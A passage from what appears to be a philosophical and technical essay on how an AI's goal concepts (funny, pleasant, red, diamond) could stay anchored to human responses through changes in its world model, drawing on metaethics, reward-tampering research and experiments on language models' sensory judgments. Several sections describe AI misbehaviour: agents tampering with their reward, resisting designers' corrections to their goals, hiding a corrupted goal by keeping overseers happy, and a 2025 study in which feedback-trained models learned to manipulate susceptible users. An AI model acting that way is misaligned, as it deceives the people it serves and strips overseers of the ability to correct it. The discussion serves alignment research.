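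The designers also have to specify the date at which people's responses count. Vallentyne notes that on a rigid account tied to the speaker, "wrong" becomes like "now", whose reference depends on when someone says it. If the agent's instructions mention "people as they actually are" and another company copies those instructions into a new machine in 2060, the new machine will have a different goal. Vallentyne suggests tying later uses of the word to the responses of whoever first used it. This keeps the reference fixed, but someone then has to trace the word's history, and the first users may not have had the best responses.

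A flexible agent has less to store, because it can tell the joke to whoever is in the theatre and watch them. It still has to recognise people and amusement in its current model, but it doesn't have to preserve a description of anyone's mind from an earlier model. Anchoring the concept to such a description better protects people from manipulation, but it also leaves the concept more exposed to the changes of ontology that response-dependent concepts were supposed to survive.

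### Learning to see that something is wrong

People sometimes change their responses for the better. Suppose the comedy agent has a third option, a course on a difficult kind of comedy. At present 30 of the 100 people would find that comedy funny, but after the course 85 would, and they would be glad they had taken it. The course's flexible score is 85 and its rigid score is 30. The rigid agent rejects both the course and altering people, because each scores less than the 60 it can get by writing better jokes. The flexible agent prefers the course to the jokes but prefers altering people to both. Neither agent can distinguish education from manipulation, because neither score depends on *how* people's responses changed.

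It matters little if people miss out on a kind of comedy, but a rigid anchor could do more harm in morality. If slave owners had built an agent rigidly anchored to their own approval, it would have classified their grandchildren's condemnation of slavery as a decline in moral judgement and, if it could, prevented it. McDowell insists that a rigid account would be unacceptable if it implied that "we, as we are, already have everything straight".

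The natural repair is to anchor the goal to the responses people would have now if they knew more and reasoned better. Johnston's account does this, as does the older ideal observer theory, on which an act is wrong if a perfectly informed and benevolent observer would disapprove. Both allow that the slave owners could be mistaken. However, Vallentyne warns in a note that the more ideal the observers are, the less they resemble us, and the less obvious it is why their responses should matter to our decisions. Ideal conditions also don't answer Koons's point about upbringing. If the designers stipulate a correct upbringing, they have assumed the answer, and if they remove all upbringing, he thinks the responses will be too crude to settle much.

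Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, raises a further difficulty for any theory that equates values with what we are disposed to value. A person may care a great deal about having a spotless house while doubting that it has much value. Lewis held that we ignore the possibility of such a gap because no such possibility exists. Svavarsdóttir thinks the theory may be better as a proposal for reforming our concept than as an account of it. She also suggests that when we wonder whether something is valuable, perhaps we want to think and feel our way through the question, not just learn the answer. In that case, an oracle who told us the answer would be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer on the first page of a thriller. An agent that accurately computed our idealised responses and acted on them at once would likewise get the values right but leave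 us no part in finding them.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Responses also drift without anyone trying to change them. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for another group the proportion fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people of the change, and when they offered money for consistent answers. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

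The researchers found the same pattern with 800 computer-generated faces. As threatening faces became rare, people judged milder faces to be threatening. In another experiment, people acted as an ethics committee and decided whether to allow 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected ambiguous ones that they would have allowed before.

In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), Levari attributes the shift to an older theory, on which people judge an item partly by its position in the range of items and partly by its rank among them. An invented example shows how that could work. Put the dots on a scale from 0 (purple) to 100 (blue), and suppose that people call a dot blue when the average of its position and its rank, both written as fractions, exceeds 0.5. Take a dot at 40:

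- *Dots spread evenly over the scale:* position 0.40, rank 0.40, average 0.40, so "purple".
- *Only 6% of dots above 50, the rest spread evenly below:* position 0.40, rank 0.94 × 40/50 = 0.752, average 0.576, so "blue".

The dot, the light and the eye are the same in both cases. Only the other dots have changed.

Later experiments suggest some limits to the effect. Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that when they told people after each answer whether it was correct, people tended to miss rare items instead of expanding the category. Such feedback works like a rigid anchor, and experimenters can give it for dots because they know where each one lies on the scale. Nobody can give it for research ethics without first deciding which proposals are unethical. Devine and colleagues reported that older adults' judgements shifted less than younger adults' did. In another study (2022), Devine and colleagues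 showed young women pictures of bodies and found that as thin bodies became more common, the women judged more of the others to be overweight.

These experiments concern borderline cases. Nobody came to see a deep purple dot as blue, and a theorist could keep the colour concept fixed by adding to conditions C that the observer has recently seen an even mixture of colours. It is harder to say what the right mixture of research proposals would be. The reviewers who became stricter may have lost their sense of proportion, or they may finally have had time to notice lesser wrongs. Suppose a proposal counts as worrying if people would reject it at the time. An agent that tries to eliminate worrying proposals will then make people worry more about the ones that remain. It could instead show reviewers many appalling proposals, after which they would find the merely dubious ones acceptable.

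### Agents that can influence the preferences they serve

The computer scientists Everitt, Hutter and colleagues faced the same choice in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (first posted in 2019), which studies agents that can change the function that determines their reward. In one example, an agent earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area, but it can also alter its reward function so that worthless rocks count. If the agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, it has a reason to make that change. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent instead evaluate future states by its *current* reward function. This rigid anchor has a similar drawback, because the agent, like Bostrom's capable agents, has a reason to keep its goal even when its designers want to correct a mistake. They also describe a version of this agent that ignores how a new reward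 function would change its later actions, so it has no reason to change the function or to protect it.

When the reward comes from a person's feedback, the agent can instead treat the feedback as evidence about what the person really wants. The agent then gains nothing by misleading the person, because corrupting the evidence doesn't change what the person really wants. This works well if there is a fact about what the person wants and it stays fixed, like the position of a dot on the scale. It gives the agent no guidance if the person's preferences can change.

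*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of evaluating an agent's behaviour when people's preferences change over time, possibly because of what the agent does. One uses the preferences people have at the start, which corresponds to a rigid anchor. Another uses the preferences they have at each moment, which corresponds to a flexible anchor. A third uses the preferences people would have developed if the agent hadn't interfered. This allows for the ordinary changes of growing up, but the agent has to work out what would have happened without its interference, and people left alone may still develop bad preferences.

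The most cautious option accepts a plan only if people would prefer it to inaction by every set of preferences they might have. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people will be amused if the comedy agent does nothing. Writing better jokes passes, because it scores 60 by both present and later standards. Altering people fails, because it scores 10 by present standards, but the comedy course also fails, with 30. Carroll and colleagues found that every option they examined either permits some influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be very useful, and they doubted that there is a simple solution.

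*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published in 2025, made the flexible case less hypothetical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models learned manipulative tactics when these won better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. The average rating would not have revealed the problem, because the manipulated users were satisfied too.

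## What could anchor the goal concepts of an AI

Even if the designers of the comedy agent have settled whose sense of humour counts, the agent must still care about amusement after its model of the world changes. People seem to manage this without effort, since students usually still enjoy jokes after a course in quantum mechanics. If we knew what keeps people's values stable, we could ask whether an AI has anything similar.

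### A built-in picture of the world

Yudkowsky offers an explanation in Arbital's entry on rescuing the utility function. In his view, everyone starts life with a picture of the world in which warmth and colour are basic qualities, and human emotions attach to that picture. People can later learn to imagine heat as particles colliding, but that image gives no one a pleasant feeling of warmth. The built-in picture survives changes of theory. Physicists still enjoyed hot baths after they gave up caloric, the fluid once thought to carry heat. So a person who values warmth can keep that value by adopting the rule of also imagining warmth whenever they think of particles in rapid disordered motion.

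That gives an agent a way to keep the value, but not yet a reason to. An agent that learns what heat is, like Arbital's imaginary species, can consistently either value disordered kinetic energy or erase its feelings about warmth. Yudkowsky compares agents that take either option with a third, confused agent, which still has the feelings but can't reconcile them with what it has learned. He concedes that a desire for coherence doesn't settle which of the other two the confused agent should become. He appeals instead to intuitions that confused creatures like us still have, such as that valuing nothing at all would be a poor outcome. This appeal would not persuade an agent that had already erased its feelings.

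People have some extra protection because they can't edit their emotions. Someone who has decided that only a basic, irreducible heat would be worth having still feels good in the sun, and Yudkowsky thinks such a person may "snap out of it". An AI that could rewrite itself might act on the same conclusion immediately and have no feeling left to make it reconsider. Other AIs may never have had the feeling. De Blanc's temperature agent has only a formula about atoms, so when the formula stops applying, the agent has no basis for choosing one repair over another.

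The feelings also help people recover from bad theories. Someone who believed that caloric was what made warmth good, and then learned that caloric doesn't exist, can go back to the feeling they had before they heard of it and start again, rather than search for the most similar fluid. Yudkowsky recommends this for a believer who equated goodness with God's will and then lost their faith. It doesn't work for creatures whose mistake is inborn. He imagines aliens with an innate sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. They have no earlier feeling to return to, so they might settle for a queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows more. The temperature agent is worse off than these aliens, who have feelings about queens to guide them.

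Going back to the original feelings has a drawback for people too. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology helped produce opposition to slavery. If people threw out every moral conviction that grew from a factual mistake, they might throw out their opposition to slavery. He leaves open how much of a person's explicit morality a rescue should preserve.

### What a damaged goal looks like

If an AI's goal concepts have no anchor, or a poor one, the result depends on how its goal changes. Armstrong ranked the ways the goal could change by how dangerous he thought they were.

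| State of the agent after the crisis | Danger | Armstrong's reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can't understand the world | None | It can't do anything, though this is very unlikely |
| Its goal is scrambled and its actions don't affect its score | Low | It will probably do nothing |
| Its goal is scrambled but its actions do affect its score | Very high | People may at least notice the change |
| It has the old goal with a lot of noise | Greatest | People will find the change hard to notice |
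| It has the old goal with a little noise | High | Some safety precautions may still work |

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought this was too optimistic about scrambled goals, because an agent that can barely affect its score still has a reason to collect resources in case it finds a way, much as the soul counter acts for the sake of unlikely worlds. He also doubted that people would find a scrambled goal easier to notice, since a clever agent would see the advantage of keeping them happy. Another commenter pointed out that an agent's parts may keep working after its main goal stops making sense. A subsystem that manages memory, for instance, could end up directing the whole agent.

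Armstrong's ranking implies that an anchor that only approximately preserves a goal may be little better than no anchor. People who want an agent to increase happiness could more easily notice that it had started collecting gravel than that it was pursuing something close to happiness.

### A corridor with one more square

A goal stated in terms of the agent's own inputs does not need translating when the agent's model of the world changes. The toy world that de Blanc used to test his translation method shows how much this matters. A robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and its sensor reports only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

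De Blanc looks for a table, φ, that gives the probability that each new square corresponds to each old one. His program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. If the robot translates its position into the old model, takes a step there and translates back, the result should match a step in the new model. The sensor readings should match as well. This was the best result in ten runs:

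| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the utility of a new square *s*, the robot takes the old utility of each old square *r* and weights it by the table:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r, s) · U₀(r)

De Blanc's robot wants to stand at the right end, so U₀ is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. We can apply the same table to a robot that wants to stand on the second square:

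- *Right end:* (0, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).
- *Second square:* (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0).

The goal of standing at the right end carries over unchanged to the longer corridor. The other goal becomes a mixture because the old second square was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits square two and the second fits square three. The designers never had to say which description they meant, just as the designers of the Newtonian agent never had to say whose clock it should use.

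The mixture can change what the robot does. If each step lowers utility by 0.6, a robot on the third square of the old corridor would move to the second, because 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is more than the 0 it would get by staying. In the new corridor, a robot on the third square would stay there, because 0.503 is more than 0.4.

The concept of the right end survives the change of model because the sensor detects that end in both models. But a robot whose goal is only for the sensor to read "right end" could achieve it anywhere by stopping and holding a picture of the end wall in front of the sensor, much like the agent that showed its own webcam pictures of diamonds.

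Thomas Colthurst, commenting on the paper, found a different problem with translation. Suppose a robot believes it can stand at any of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and prefers higher numbers. It then discovers 100 finer positions, numbered 0 to 99. If it translates by dropping the last digit, positions 40 to 49 all score 4, so it has no reason to move from 40 to 49. It would be more sensible to let the score rise steadily. Someone replied that de Blanc's table contains probabilities and can therefore produce gradual changes. Colthurst argued more broadly that the designers must give the robot preferences about how to extend its goal, for example that nearby positions should have similar scores. He thought evolution had left him without adequate preferences of this kind, because it had given him a liking for sugar and a fear of spiders but no way to apply either to a quantum wave function.

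Christiano suggested that the robot might never need to translate. If designers state an agent's goal and its initial beliefs in a single ontology, the agent can't abandon that ontology. When it meets new phenomena, it will either grow increasingly confused or model them in terms of the original ontology. A robot that can think only of four squares might conclude that one of its steps sometimes fails. Its model would still contain a definite "second square", but the designers might not be able to say which part of the real floor that was. Christiano accepts that such a goal may no longer match reality in the way the designers intended, even if the agent's concept stays the same. The diamond machine that believed in an enormous computer outside its world had this problem.

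### Human responses as the agent represents them

A goal about what amuses people avoids the trick with the picture, but the agent still has to find people and their amusement in each new model of the world. John Wentworth calls the general form of this difficulty the pointers problem.

*The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on latent variables, such as another person's happiness, which a mind infers rather than observes. We see a smile, which could be a grimace, but we care about whether the person is happy. We even care about the happiness of people we will never hear of, though our behaviour gives an observer no evidence that we do.

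An AI therefore can't discover what people value just by asking them to rank what they see. Wentworth imagines an AI showing someone pictures from different possible worlds. In one world, an unreported genocide is going on in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the genocide doesn't lower that world's ranking. Mass graves appear only in news photographs, and the person ranks the worlds with those photographs low. The AI may conclude that people object to the reporting of genocide. Asking people to rank the AI's *actions* instead helps only if they understand the actions. Nobody before modern biology could have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

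The problem is worst when a person's model of the world is wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that the value applies to.

Amusement is easier to anchor than the happiness of ghosts, which affects nothing anyone observes. Wentworth points out that some latent variables correspond to patterns in the world. Examining one tree teaches us about other trees, so an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern too. Similarly, a person's amusement at one joke helps predict whether they will repeat it to friends, laugh at the next one or come back for another show. An AI that understood people well would have a use for some such variable, whatever it thought people were made of.

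One reply to Wentworth questioned whether designers should look for a general method of matching one model to another. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and an AI could learn their opinions about good and bad ways of coping. For example, a family that stops believing in ghosts may still want to put flowers on a grave out of respect for the dead. An AI that knew this would not cancel the flowers when it concluded that ghosts don't exist. This suggestion makes people's judgement part of the anchor, so it depends on people understanding the change well enough to have an opinion about it.

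### Concepts that keep earning rewards

A physicist who learns that particles have no precise locations doesn't conclude that it is safe to step out of a sixth-floor window. Kaj Sotala, who has written about how an AI might learn human concepts, explains this by the purpose that concepts serve. He draws on reinforcement learning, a method of training agents by rewarding them. The value of a state there is the total reward an agent can expect to receive starting from that state. If a state has no reward of its own but leads directly to a reward of 5, its value is 5, ignoring any discount for delay.

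Sotala proposes that people, like such agents, form concepts that group situations by value. One of his examples is a DeepMind program that learned to play Space Invaders. It came to represent some screens as similar because they were about equally promising, although they looked different. On this account, the physicist keeps the everyday concept of location because it helps in dealing with food, friends and hard pavements, which still matter. Quantum concepts help with other things the physicist wants, such as making discoveries.

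People extend concepts in the same way. When aeroplanes appeared, people had to decide whether the concept of owning land covered the air above it, which they had never needed to settle before. Sotala thinks they decided by considering other things they valued. For example, high-flying planes did landowners no harm, and flying would have been almost impossible if pilots had needed permission from every landowner below.

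Sotala hopes that an AI could adapt as the physicist in his example does. If its designers have rewarded it for staying in a box, and it then learns that "location" has no precise meaning in physics, it should redraw its concepts in whatever way earns the most reward, with the reward still defined over the old model. He says that he has no rigorous version of this. His example depends heavily on the physicist's hunger, which the body goes on producing whatever the physicist believes. An AI needs something equally persistent. If its reward is an incoming signal, it may prefer to tamper with the signal. If its reward is a function of the old model, it has to keep that model accurate, which brings back the difficulty that Christiano raised.

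In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner worked out a more detailed version of this approach. He imagines a robot that has already learned an ordinary concept of diamond from a large body of human data. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects that they substitute for diamonds. It then learns to solve mazes and win chess games to reach a diamond. Each reward strengthens the parts of the network that led to it, including the diamond concept. When the robot develops stranger and more advanced concepts, they don't displace the diamond concept, because it already leads to rewards and so has what Turner calls "job security". Nobody has to define a diamond, because the robot seeks things that resemble typical diamonds.

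Turner's robot would make plenty of diamonds but would not maximise them, so his story does not solve the original diamond problem. He also lists a sudden change of ontology among his open questions. If a robot that thinks it has a body learns that it is a program running on many servers, it isn't obvious how it will interpret "near a diamond".

Nate Soares, another AI-safety researcher, objected that training would probably also make the robot attached to glittering things and cut stones. Once the robot began to reflect, it would have to resolve conflicts among its attachments, and Soares saw no reason to expect the one to diamonds to prevail. He compared this to someone who loudly enjoys mocking an opposing group but has a quiet doubt about doing so. After reflection, the doubt may remain and the enjoyment may not. Turner replied that a robot motivated mainly by diamonds would reject any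 change to its values that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds.

His reply is plausible for changes that the robot recognises as changes of value, but weaker for revisions of the concept itself. A robot deciding whether laboratory-grown diamonds are diamonds can't settle the matter by asking which answer leads to more diamonds, because each answer implies a different way of counting them.

Rewards can anchor a concept only to the extent that they distinguish it from rival concepts. If trainers reward an agent whenever an audience gives a show a high rating, the agent may learn the concept of amusement or the concept of high ratings. Both concepts fit the rewards as long as audiences rate honestly, so the trainers may not find out which one the agent learned until it can raise the ratings without amusing the audience.

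### Concepts that any good model would contain

These difficulties would matter less if any good model of the world had to contain the concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when an agent can be sure of this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

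- *Mediation:* for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* it is possible to work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two separate portions reveals the temperature of both. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

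If Λ is a natural latent, Bob's hidden variables determine it, provided that they too account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Anyone can work out Λ from either observation, so Λ is part of what the observations share, and Bob's variables must contain the information needed to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob might have used X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure that his variables determine Λ only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

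This result bears on premise 3 of the argument from responses, that an acceptable new physics must still predict people's responses. It was unclear whether a theory that predicted every wince and cry would also have to include pain. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that, if pain were a natural latent over that behaviour, the theory would have to include it, in the sense that someone could calculate the pain from the theory's variables.

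Real behaviour meets the conditions only roughly. Suppose that half of a group of patients are in pain, that X₁ is what a patient says and X₂ is whether the patient winces, and that each indicates the truth 90% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that mediation holds exactly. We can measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Someone who has only one of the two signs is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the pain. The theorem limits the uncertainty that could remain for someone who knew all of Bob's variables to twice that amount:

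- *Signs that are 90% reliable:* 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits.
- *Signs that are 99% reliable:* 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits.

At most one bit of information was missing to begin with, so a limit of 0.94 guarantees almost nothing. Bob's model may still represent pain very well, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

A lasting trait may be a better natural latent than a passing pain. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of how the die is loaded, which makes the loading a good natural latent. A person's sense of humour might be similar, since we could estimate it from their reactions to either of two sets of 500 jokes. But the estimates would disagree if the person's taste changed between the two sets.

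The guarantee also has limits that more evidence can't remove. Wentworth and Lorell note that some sets of observations have no natural latent. When there is one, Bob's variables determine it under the theorem, but Bob may have no word for it or may not care about it. In the case of pain, the theorem applies to whatever reports and winces have in common. An illusionist would say that this is all there is to pain, but someone who thinks that pain has a private quality would say that the theorem might not cover that quality.

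Experiments can test whether trained networks develop the same concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that capable models are converging on a shared representation of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly just because they are larger. When the researchers corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in how the models arrange items overall disappeared, but the models still tended to place the same items close together. For example, two models might both put crimson next to scarlet but arrange the other colours differently.

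Another result counts against the hypothesis. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of overall similarity. Untrained models contain no information about the world, so a high score on this measure can't by itself show that two models have learned to represent the same world. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction Gröger and colleagues applied can itself make overall convergence disappear, so the models may be converging after all.

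One critic of such hypotheses argued in 2026 that even complete convergence would prove little about reality. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people choose what to photograph and write about, so models trained on this material learn the world as it appears to people. The critic doubts that even temperature is simply there to be found, because physicists have to choose which details of a gas to ignore. A model trained only on protein folding might develop concepts that we have no words for.

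For a concept such as "red" or "funny", this criticism is partly good news. Designers need the AI to group things as people do, which human data encourages, whether or not an alien would use the same concepts to describe reality. Redness may not be a natural latent over surfaces, since the reflectances of red things look like a jumble to a physicist. But it could be one over people's *verdicts*, because two people with normal eyesight usually agree about whether a tomato is red. Any AI that needs to predict those verdicts would benefit from representing what they have in common. The critic's warning still applies to later systems, which developers may train on something other than human photographs and writing.

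### Borrowing our responses

A colour-blind man can want a red car and buy one. He may not be able to tell it from a green one by sight, but he can ask the dealer or read the label. His word "red" refers to the same colour as everyone else's, because he means by it what other people mean and accepts their corrections. An AI that has never been amused could use "funny" in the same way, because our responses would anchor its concept.

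Unlike a stored definition, deference to people's responses still works if the AI replaces its model of physics. The AI can still ask people whether a joke is funny, because their answers arrive as inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. But the AI is supposed to care about what people find funny, not just what they say. If it cared only about their answers, it could bribe them to call a joke funny. So deference requires both a stable way to receive answers and a way to refer to the people who give them. An AI that can alter people's responses may also corrupt the standard it consults.

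Deference also works less well if the AI has to act without asking. A colour-blind person usually knows what it is like to see, even if not what it is like to see red. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual respect but has no access to first-person experience. He compares it to a colour scientist who knows everything about the physics and biology of vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He suggests that people might find a way to supply what the AI lacks, either continually or in advance. If "pleasant" is tied to how experiences feel, the AI would depend on people for examples, and it might generalise badly from them to an animal or a digital mind that couldn't report its feelings.

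Even if an AI perfectly understands what people find funny or painful, it may not care. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this point about morality. If there are objective moral truths, an AI might discover them as it would a theorem, and reach the same answer as a human or an extraterrestrial. But recognising an obligation "is fundamentally different from being necessitated" to fulfil it. Yudkowsky likewise denies that every powerful mind that knew what was right would feel compelled to do it.

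The colour-blind buyer can care about a response he does not share. If his daughter loves red and he wants to please her, he has a reason to get the colour right even though he has no reaction to it. An AI could similarly have the goal of giving people what they find pleasant, if its designers or its training managed to instil it. The concepts in that goal also need an anchor. After its model of the world has changed, an AI that wants to defer to people must still recognise people and distinguish a sincere answer from one it has coerced.

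### What ants would want from relativity

Deferring to people assumes that they have something useful to say about the AI's options. Conitzer doubts this if the AI is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and uses imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants to illustrate the problem.

In one memoir, the humans do only what ants can ask for. They build bridges and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, and when an infection arrives the colonies die. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them there. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm. Other humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another memoir, humans spread through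 the galaxy to protect the ants but treat the ant hill as sacred, so they may not change it or move it to another planet, although some ants might have liked to go.

The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which studies what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council decides, though its members disagree, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer questions whether there is any fact for the Council to discover, since an ant that could understand relativity would have to be very different from an actual ant.

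The fungus example suggests why designers might prefer a goal based on responses. If ants can suffer, an infected ant suffers whether or not it has a concept of fungus, so a helper that aimed to reduce suffering would have a reason to develop the drug. The helper can learn something from responses to situations that the responder has no words for. Conitzer considers a Council that simply maximises the ants' pleasure minus their pain. He objects that this would reflect the Council's own view of what is good for ants more than anything in the ants' concepts or desires.

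People differ from ants here, because they have the concepts of pleasure and pain and could choose that goal themselves. But they would choose it without having considered most of the situations in which the AI would apply it. For example, few people have an opinion about whether a passenger's pleasure should be measured by the ship's clock or the Earth's. Conitzer allows that an AI might be only moderately more intelligent than we are, so that people could follow its explanations with enough effort and help. If so, the AI could explain relativity and ask them which clock they meant.

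## What trained models show about borrowed and missing responses

The colour-blind buyer can use the word "red" because other people see red and he accepts their corrections. Language models learned their sensory and evaluative words in a similar way, mostly from text written by people who had the responses. Researchers have tested how closely the models' use of these words follows human responses. They have also looked for states inside the models that work like responses of their own, which might keep a concept's meaning stable when there is nobody to ask.

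### Colour, pitch and taste from text

An early study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), tested how three OpenAI models rated the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds or tastes from 0 to 1. The models did not see the colours or hear the sounds. The colour prompts contained hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Each prompt also included people's ratings of three other pairs. The table shows how well the models' ratings correlated with human data, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

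| Kind of judgment | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The low figure for consonants partly reflects disagreement among people. When the researchers split their participants into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. For consonants, GPT-4 therefore did about as well as another group of people would have.

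GPT-4's ratings also arranged the colours in a wheel, as people's do, although wavelengths run in a straight line from short to long. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a hex code already contains part of the human response. Engineers chose its three numbers to suit the three types of cone in the human eye.

Marjieh and colleagues had people and models name 330 colours in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark and light blue. GPT-4's most frequent choice was the dark-blue word for 18 of the colours and the light-blue word for 33. For Russian speakers, the numbers were 29 and 26. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so GPT-4's judgments depended partly on the language it was using. Its choices didn't match people's exactly. In English, it favoured "turquoise" for 46 colours, while people favoured it for only 15.

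OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but the images didn't seem to help with colour in particular. GPT-4 beat the average of the other two models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, and images can't explain the improvement for taste. Marjieh and colleagues attributed the improvements to richer training on text.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found more evidence that images matter. They had four models rate about 4,442 words, using the instructions that earlier researchers had given to people. Seven scales covered qualities that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how good or bad or how exciting a thing is. Six covered how much people experience it through each sense, and five covered how much they experience it through actions of the legs,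 hands or other parts of the body. One question, for example, was how much you experience a flower by smelling.

Xu and colleagues compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. With four models, there were 28 comparisons on the general scales, and in 16 of them the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. This was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement. Models trained on images came closer to people than text-only models from the same company, especially on scales related to sight. A scale's connection with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Google's Gemini improved on PaLM. The companies had changed other things too, but a general improvement wouldn't explain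 why the scales related to sight gained most. Newer models are not always closer to people, though. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 matched human ratings better than its successor GPT-4o.

The scale from bad to good was among those the models recovered best, which is encouraging for a goal about what people find pleasant. Even GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, reached a correlation of 0.90 with people on this scale. So a model may have a good idea of which things people like while knowing little about what those things are like to smell or hold.

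### What comes to mind for "justice"

A model may also have information about human responses without using it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, a task that psychologists had given to people. For "art", a person might list a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and mere word association) and compared how often each category came up for each word.

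On the listing task, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models relied more on word association and mentioned emotions less than people did. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and the larger models weren't reliably better. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly to rate words for qualities of this kind, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. An AI that has to decide for itself what is relevant faces a situation more like the listing task.

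Chlapanis and colleagues discuss "justice" among other abstract words, but a model that can list associations with the word may still be unable to judge whether a division is fair. Similarly, a model that classifies "humorous" as positive may be unable to identify which jokes people find funny. Researchers could test fairness judgments more directly with the 8–2 split, which people refused more or less often depending on what else the proposer could have offered. A model that used only the shares would give the same answer in every case. Researchers could also compare a model's ratings of jokes with an audience's, but close agreement would show only that the model can predict amusement, not that it can judge when amusement is merited.

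### Points against pain

An animal that tolerates cold to reach better food, but only up to a point, seems to be weighing one feeling against another. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this kind of experiment for language models. The model's goal was to get as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3, and it would receive the number it picked. In one version, the prompt said that picking 3 would also bring a moment of pain, with an intensity between 1 and 10 or a label from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, picking 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times on nine models.

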